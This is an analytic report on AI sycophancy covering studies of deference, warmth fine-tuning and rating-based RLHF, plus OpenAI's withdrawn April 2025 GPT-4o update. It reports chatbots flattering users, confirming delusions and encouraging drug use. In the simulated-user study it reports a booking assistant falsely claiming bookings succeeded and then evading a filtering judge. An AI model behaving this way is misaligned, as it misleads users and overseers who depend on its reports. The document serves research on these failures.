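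A user's opinion may itself be evidence that a sensible adviser would take into account. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to a user's false belief is largely a failure of the useful process by which models revise their answers in light of new information. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from a credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

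The user's mistake also swayed the models about equally whether the user would see the answer or only a private grader would. Accuracy was the only stated standard in both versions. This counts against the idea that chatbots humour the user but would tell somebody else the truth.

Training could still be a cause of models' agreement with unsupported claims, because a habit that raters rewarded could persist when no rater is present. Shapira and colleagues present their account as a refinement of the approval-based one. They also found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

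The candle seller's "I'm sure" should change the estimate only slightly if founders who fail are almost as likely to be sure as those who succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of founders whose shops last were sure beforehand, against 50 per cent of those whose shops fail. If the chance of success was 0.5 before she spoke, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 1 by 60/50, giving odds of 1.2 and a chance of about 0.55. An answer of 0.68 would make sense only if sure founders were more than twice as common among the successes as among the failures. If she reported that two coachloads of tourists stop outside every day, that could justify a larger change. Botas and colleagues tried to exclude this kind of evidence by choosing claims on which users were unlikely to know anything new, and by dropping prompts that supplied any. The objection therefore applies less to their scores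 than to tests that let users give reasons.

The objection matters more for attempts to cure sycophancy. Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggestion 21 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 27 per cent when it came from a reliable source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 was less sycophantic partly because it was harder to persuade in general. Shapira and colleagues also took two smaller models and set to zero 1,000 of the weights that supported deference to users. The models then became less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise or validation, so their account mainly concerns endorsing an opinion.

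### What warmth does to accuracy

The reply to the bereaved man shows that a chatbot can validate a feeling without endorsing a mistake. Training a chatbot to be warmer may still make it more likely to endorse mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

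The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user added a false belief to the question and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one illustration, a user who felt low suggested that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning itself, rather than warmth, had made the warm models less reliable. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. The warm and cold replies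 may have differed in more than warmth, so the comparison is strong but not perfect evidence that warmth was the cause.

The warmth training didn't reward the models for winning approval, but it may have amplified a habit they already had. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible sources: human conversations in which warmth and honesty conflict, and earlier training in which raters preferred warmth to correctness. A developer who ignored user ratings and only wanted to give an existing model a friendlier tone might still make it more inclined to tell users they are right. The effect could be smaller in commercial products, whose developers may use more elaborate training, or larger in companion apps, which may train on more intimate conversations than Ibrahim and colleagues did.

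## Approval: how user ratings reward agreement

A user usually rates an answer long before she could find out whether the advice was any good. Suppose a chatbot can give the candle seller a true but unwelcome answer, that the shop will probably struggle, or a false and agreeable one, that it will probably thrive. With invented figures, the true answer earns a thumbs-up 60 per cent of the time. The false answer earns one 90 per cent of the time if she doesn't notice the error, and 10 per cent of the time if she does. If she notices with probability *q*, the false answer's chance of a thumbs-up is

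0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q* = 0.9 − 0.8*q*.

This is more than 0.6 whenever *q* is less than 0.375. If users like her catch fewer than 37.5 per cent of false answers, a chatbot trained on their ratings does better by flattering them.

People catch some errors much more easily than others. Say the candle seller also asks whether a spreadsheet formula she wrote adds up her monthly costs, and it doesn't. If the chatbot tells her that it does, she will probably see that the total looks wrong. Let her notice 80 per cent of errors about formulas but only 10 per cent of errors about the shop's prospects, and let her ask equally many questions of each kind. Three chatbots would then earn these shares of thumbs-ups:

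| Chatbot | On formulas | On forecasts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always agrees with her | 26% | 82% | 54% |
| Tells the truth about formulas, agrees about forecasts | 60% | 82% | 71% |

A chatbot that agrees with users about everything gets lower ratings than an honest one. The highest-rated chatbot is accurate when users can check its answers and flattering when they can't. It would also seem trustworthy, because it would be right whenever they checked.

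The threshold depends on how often the user approves of the true answer. If the chatbot explained the risk kindly and suggested trying a market stall first, the true answer might earn a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time, and flattery would earn more approval only if she caught fewer than 12.5 per cent of errors. A developer can therefore raise a chatbot's ratings honestly by making accurate answers more useful.

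### From the rater to the reward model to the chatbot

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse each step of this process mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with her and those that correct her. The reward model can learn to favour one group over the other only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one.

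Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of those comparisons. To match this, the reward model has to score agreeing answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, because the logistic function σ converts that gap into a probability of 0.6.

In the idealised version of reinforcement learning that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(*kr*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *r* is the answer's score, and *k* is the strength of the training, which is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is smaller. If the starting model agrees with the false belief 30 per cent of the time, the odds of agreement are 3 to 7. With the score gap of 0.41, training multiplies those odds by 1.5 when *k* is 1, by about 7.6 when *k* is 5 and by about 58 when *k* is 10. The chatbot then agrees 39, 76 or 96 per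 cent of the time, although the raters split only 60 to 40.

The reward model can learn to favour agreement even from balanced data. If half the prompts come from hopeful founders and half from gloomy ones, and raters mildly prefer agreement in both cases, the reward model learns to favour whichever view the user holds.

The effect has limits. Training can only amplify a tendency that the starting model has, so a model that almost never endorses the false belief will hardly change. Training also may not favor agreement even when most raters prefer it. If the agreeing answer beats nine out of ten possible corrections by 60 to 40 but loses to the tenth, an excellent one, 99 times out of 100, it still wins 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the reward model's average preference depends on the average log-odds, which is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so corrections score higher on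 average. When training optimizes strongly for reward, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can still make the model agree more.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. The second possibility leads Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when people judge answers to their own prompts, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a user's thumbs-up on a reply to their own prompt is a riskier signal than a paid rater's judgment of somebody else's conversation.

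Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then tried best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As *N* grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less so on the others.

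On most of the prompts, following the reward made answers more truthful. But these prompts had known right answers, and raters probably find such answers easier to judge than a business plan.

### What early preference data rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first close study of whether human feedback encourages sycophancy. All five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. The assistants gave an argument more favourable feedback when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user challenged it. Assistants that could correctly name John Donne as the author of "Song" often discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's if the user had said it was hers.

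All five had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in human choices that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right for 71.3 per cent of pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a large preference model (also called a reward model) trained on the same data.

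Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices, though not always the best. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was modest. Under the idealised training above, even a 56 to 44 preference would raise agreement from 30 to 83 per cent when *k* is 10, if nothing offset it.

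In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, and the candidate replies included a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This figure overstates how strongly the model favours agreement, because the researchers had picked the agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction explained nothing. The model usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45 per cent of the time.

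Human judges behaved similarly. Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each explained correction with the agreeing reply. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This fits the thumbs-up example, in which flattery works best when people miss the error. The workers were judging replies to somebody else, and people who held the misconception themselves might have done worse.

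Optimizing against Claude 2's preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repeating mistakes and giving biased feedback both became more common. These results don't support a simple rule that more optimization against human preferences means more sycophancy.

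The experiments show that the Claude 2 preference model passed over better answers. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers in front of the conversation it was scoring, the same model consistently picked less sycophantic replies. In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. For about 25 per cent of the hardest misconceptions, none of the replies was truthful, so even a judge that always preferred the truth would have had to accept a sycophantic one. The preference model chose a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time, which means that for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions it chose a false reply when a truthful one was available.

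### Training on simulated users

A chatbot knows little about a paid rater but can learn about a user from what she tells it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on user ratings to see whether the chatbots would exploit such information. Other language models played the users, since testing real people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and a training method that learns from individual good or bad ratings, like those from a thumbs-up system.

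The experiments covered four situations. In the first, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, as they might to a therapist, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

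The chatbots learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. They encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the drawbacks of harmful actions to make users more likely to try them. When a booking failed, the chatbot often claimed it had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings to error messages and couldn't check whether it had. This corresponds to a *q* close to zero in the thumbs-up example.

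Users in the first situation initially all rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues made most of them independent people who rated good advice highly, and only a small share gullible or over-dependent people who rewarded encouragement. Even when that share was 2 per cent, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they said about themselves, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. With so few such users, an auditor who sampled a hundred conversations might find two bad ones, or none.

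Two countermeasures helped only partly. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little even when those examples made up 75 per cent of the data. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often reduced harm, and none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. With the judge in place, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned instead to talk people out of booking, which was harder for the judge to detect.

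Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often gave the harmful chatbots about the same scores as the original model. Mixing in safety examples improved the scores, but the chatbots still encouraged vulnerable users.

The researchers designed the users to reward harmful answers, so the experiments can't show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues reply that a few would be enough, and the 2 per cent result supports them. But a real chatbot would have to identify these users from messier clues than a short description of their character, and the experiments used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The experiments are best read as evidence of what a model can learn from rating-based training if it can identify users who reward harmful answers.

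### How users rated worrying conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that they might leave users less in charge of their own lives. An automated system flagged conversations in which a user risked forming false beliefs, handing over moral judgments to the chatbot, or letting it make personal decisions and write personal messages for her. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the three.

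The chatbot enthusiastically confirmed false beliefs that users already suspected were true, for example that their colleagues or the intelligence services were watching them, much more often than it invented such beliefs. Most of these conversations escalated as users built further claims on each confirmation.

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of the flagged conversations than of conversations overall.

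When the transcript showed that the harm had already happened, ratings varied with the type of harm. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief still got above-average ratings. Some of these users thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes, then ended relationships or sent angry messages because of what they now believed. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values, or adopted moral judgments that weren't their own, got far lower ratings than average. Some users who had sent romantic partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot wrote things like "I regretted it instantly".

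This matches the example's split between noticed and unnoticed errors, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The classifier often relied on signs of regret to identify the second kind of harm, so low ratings there are to be expected. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

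High ratings for worrying conversations would matter most if the reward model learned from them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering behaviour. They generated up to 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose the best. Generating more replies barely changed how often the chosen one was disempowering, which suggests that the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour, though their classification of replies was noisy enough to hide a small effect. Anthropic had trained this model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have filtered out some of what users' ratings favoured. A developer that puts thumbs ratings directly into the reward, as OpenAI did with the update it withdrew in April 2025, has less of this filtering.

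### The accurate assistant that people liked less

Studies of ratings from ordinary use can't isolate the effect of the chatbot's manner. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) came closer by comparing four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and change its position only if the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" version was told to support the user and criticise gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version was told to agree even if that made its answers less accurate.

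The baseline was already agreeable. In a test of opinions about language research, where 50 per cent would be neutral, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8 per cent of the time, the baseline 71.7 per cent and the hard-sycophantic version 89.5 per cent. Three other tests compared all four:

| Version | Cleared both sides of the same quarrel | Correct after repeated challenges | Correct on neutral questions |
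|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19% | 82% | 53% |
| Baseline | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 63% | 9% | 54% |

The first column comes from pairs of stories that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. A chatbot that tells both people they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever tells the story. The last column suggests that the instructions changed only whether the model stood by an answer, not what it knew.

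Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to the four versions and had them discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline. It scored significantly lower than all three other versions on both measures, and people also trusted it less than they trusted the baseline.

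People's confidence in their own opinions fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent of those with the baseline, although the statistical evidence for a difference among the four versions was borderline. Losing confidence in a hasty opinion can be a benefit, but it may not feel like one. A developer who looked only at satisfaction scores would therefore conclude that the product was worse.

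It is unclear whether people rated the objective version lower for disagreeing or for its tone, because the instructions changed both. A warmer version that disagreed just as often might have done better. No one in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer. The accuracy figures come from factual tests, while the ratings come from discussions of policies on which reasonable people differ. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with advice from one of the four versions, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably, so higher approval doesn't necessarily mean greater usefulness.

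The two sycophantic versions didn't beat the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. The three versions' adjusted scores for respect and satisfaction were within 0.2 points of one another. This counts against the idea that more flattery always earns more approval. The baseline may already have been as agreeable as people like, or people may have liked mild agreement but discounted heavy flattery. In either case, a developer following these ratings would move from the objective version to the baseline and then have little reason to make it more sycophantic. But with about 50 people for each version, the study could have missed a small advantage that a company with millions of ratings would find.

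### Agreement before any ratings

Approval may not fully explain sycophancy, because there is some evidence of it in models that had never received ratings. Perez, Ringer and colleagues reported this evidence in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), that study found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. The finding is disputed. In 2023, a blogger known as nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, while later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

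Training on example answers can also increase agreement without ratings. Flan-PaLM-8B, a Google model tuned on such examples, repeated users' opinions 26 per cent more often than its base model, according to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). Larger models repeated users' opinions more often than smaller ones. Some models accepted plainly wrong sums when the user agreed with them, but rejected the same sums when the user expressed no opinion.

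Yao and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A model changes its answer only when the user's claim shifts it by more than the original answer's lead. For example, if a base model's correct answer led by 2 on a log-odds scale and a user's wrong suggestion took away 2.5, the model would switch. If more training raised the lead to 6 and the suggestion's effect to 4, the model would keep its answer. Counting changed answers would then make the trained model look less open to influence, although the suggestion moved it further.

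They therefore measured the lead and the movement separately in 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. Every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Later training preserved most of this ranking of sources. Deference to what a user says seems to come from pretraining, where giving weight to a claim in the text presumably helps a model predict what follows.

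Backing down in conversation, by contrast, appeared mainly after further training. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied that they didn't think that was right and asked whether it was sure. The base models mostly kept their answers. The released versions abandoned more than half of the correct answers that they had only slightly favored over the alternatives. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up even answers they had strongly favored.

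This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. This may be because developers sometimes use existing models to write the fine-tuning examples, and those models may have learned from ratings. Yao and colleagues didn't test this, and they say their study can't identify which part of the training is responsible. They studied only multiple-choice answers, mainly from small models that didn't reason before replying.

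User ratings can amplify deference that a base model already has. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. They pointed out in 2023 that a preference model which strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but it persisted. Preference training can also reduce sycophancy. Among the model families that Yao and colleagues studied, it reduced the backing down that appeared after fine-tuning in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

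## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts, and reporters later interviewed employees about how the company had chosen that version. OpenAI is one of the few companies to have publicly admitted adding users' ratings to a model's training reward and then basing the release decision on users' reactions.

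### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he also admitted that the model still "glazes too much", slang for praising lavishly.

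Over the weekend, users posted replies that they found absurd or alarming. When one user described a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick", ChatGPT called it genius and suggested investing $30,000 (VentureBeat, 2025). Another described saving a toaster at the cost of some cows and cats, in a variation on the trolley problem, and ChatGPT answered that the choice was not "wrong", just "revealing" (CNN, 2025). A third said that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual awakening journey, and the reply began, "I am so proud of you." OpenAI declined to comment on that case to the BBC (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*).

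The toaster reply is the mildest of the three, since it concerned what the user valued. The other two left out a warning the user needed. These replies don't show how often the model behaved this way, because people share the most striking replies and some users were trying to provoke it. In one case VentureBeat described, the user was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick fix. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) set out the old and new versions, which a third party had extracted from ChatGPT, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The new version replaced the line about matching the user's "vibe" with an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

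On Monday, 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model. The process took about 24 hours. Altman said on Tuesday that free users already had the previous version and that paying users would get it later that day. OpenAI published its first post about the update late on 29 April and a second, longer one on 2 May.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI's explanation changed during that week. After the Sunday-night fix, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI later said that the line about the user's vibe hadn't caused the problem, and Willison corrected his page. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

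In its second post, OpenAI said that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", but it didn't say what that signal was. It thought that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy, and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

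An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that look harmless separately can together push training towards flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer to the candle seller 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the developer gives the primary signal 70 per cent of the weight and the thumbs signal 30 per cent, the frank answer still leads by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Now suppose that memory lets the chatbot fit its praise to her more closely, so that the flattering answer leads by 3 points on the thumbs signal. If the developer uses only the primary signal, memory makes no difference and the frank answer leads by 1. A team that tested each change separately would therefore have approved both. With both changes, however, the frank answer's lead is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and training pushes towards flattery.

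OpenAI's tests didn't catch the update's flattery. The update generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the training reward. If users rate flattery highly in training, they will probably do the same in a test.

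Some employees who talked to the model before the release told colleagues that it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users.

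OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and in its second post it described this decision as "the wrong call".

### The New York Times account

Seven months later, The New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than forty current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It reported that engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH performed best in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

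Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the newspaper describes a more specific warning than OpenAI does.

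The newspaper also gave engagement a larger role than OpenAI, which had written only that its A/B tests look at "usage patterns". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT. If the four employees are right, HH did well on an engagement signal as well as on approval. This does not show that OpenAI used return rates as a reward in training. The newspaper and OpenAI both said that the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

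OpenAI called the restored version's behaviour "more balanced". The newspaper identified that version as GG, an update from late March, and pointed out that Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG may well have been more balanced than HH but still flattered people.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, which then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November the company faced five wrongful-death suits. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Again, Stirring Backlash From Loyal ChatGPT Users* (2026), lawsuits that refer to GPT-4o allege that overly agreeable answers can reinforce harmful or delusional beliefs.

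These cases mostly concern GPT-4o over a longer period than the few days when HH was the default. Raine, for example, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. This list can't show how many would have had a crisis anyway, or how much the chatbot's agreeableness contributed.

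### How much the case proves

By OpenAI's account, user approval influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then in the decision to launch. A company has little reason to invent this admission, but it is a fairly comfortable one, since listening too closely to customers sounds better than neglecting safety. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that OpenAI had substantially cut its safety workforce in the year before the update. The cuts might help explain why OpenAI had no sycophancy test ready in time, but the newspaper reported that work on one was already under way.

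The evidence about the thumbs signal itself is weaker. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". To isolate the signal's effect, it would have to retrain the update without the thumbs reward, change nothing else, and compare how sycophantic the two versions were. Testing every combination of the three changes it named would take eight versions. OpenAI has published no such comparison. Its earlier tests of the separate changes can't substitute for one, because no release test measured sycophancy.

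GPT-4o's earlier behaviour also suggests that the thumbs signal isn't the whole explanation. If that signal was new in HH, it can't have made GG sycophantic. But it may not have been entirely new, because OpenAI's first post describes "incorporating user signals" such as thumbs ratings as though this were its usual way of teaching its models. OpenAI may have used the ratings before in a weaker or less direct form. Either way, the case fits Yao and colleagues' finding that sycophancy can come from several stages of training.

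It is unclear whether most users disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that OpenAI's "most vocal" users hated it, and those users pressured OpenAI to act by posting screenshots. OpenAI monitored feedback after the launch but hasn't published the ratings. If most other users kept pressing thumbs-up, HH would have scored well enough on OpenAI's usual measures to be kept.

The model's clumsiness may also have helped people notice the flattery. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it. He expects later flattery to be more skilful and harder to spot. A candle seller who sees the chatbot call a plan to sell excrement brilliant has reason to doubt its praise for her shop. If HH had been only a little too hopeful about everybody's plans, it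 would have passed the same tests and might never have set off a public complaint.

### Promised changes and later scores

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to stop a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates. In its first post, it had said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting feedback. This would still reward users' reactions, though later ones. It would catch bad advice about a candle shop if the owner had time to see the shop fail and blamed the chatbot.

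The next large release was GPT-5, in August 2025. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI explained that changing a system prompt has a more limited effect than further training. This time it therefore scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On its fixed test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

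This is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it itself and didn't define the scale. A model trained to lower a sycophancy score may learn to avoid whatever the scorer looks for, such as gushing adjectives, while still agreeing in subtler ways. Measuring real conversations is a better check, though OpenAI didn't say whether it judged them the same way as in training. OpenAI also kept using users' reactions to train GPT-5's router, which sent each question to the faster or slower model. The training signals included how often users preferred a response, as well as measured correctness.

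After GPT-5, OpenAI turned much of its attention to neighbouring problems. In an October 2025 addendum to the card, OpenAI described an update made with more than 170 mental health experts, and introduced tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that November, it gave no sycophancy score. It did compare three versions of its fast model on the newer tests. The figures give the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies, so higher is better:

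| Version of the fast model | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.688 | 0.251 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.986 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.945 | 0.883 |

The August version did badly on both tests in the same month that OpenAI reported the model's drop in sycophancy. OpenAI deliberately built the tests from conversations that its existing models handled poorly, so the low scores don't represent ordinary use. But they suggest that a model can flatter less and still respond badly to people who are deluded or dependent on it.

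The small decline between October and November coincided with a reported push for more daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October, telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI then described GPT-5.1 Instant as "more conversational" than its predecessor. The timing doesn't show that the push caused the decline, and OpenAI's measurements on real conversations were too uncertain to confirm that emotional reliance had become worse.

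Later system cards don't give a continuous record of sycophancy. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model was largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant on emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, but gives no separate result for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests measure whether an answer breaks a policy. An answer that overrates a candle shop's prospects breaks no rule about emotional dependence, so a good result on these tests is little evidence about flattery.

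The low score that Botas and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol comes from outside OpenAI, but their test and OpenAI's 2025 score measure different things, so the two results don't form a trend.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Thousands of users protested, and Altman restored it for paying subscribers within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model permanently, and it did so on 13 February. A petition to keep it had collected more than 20,000 signatures.

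OpenAI justified the removal by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, from an estimate of 100 million daily users, while Clubic put it at 800,000, from a total of 800 million. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

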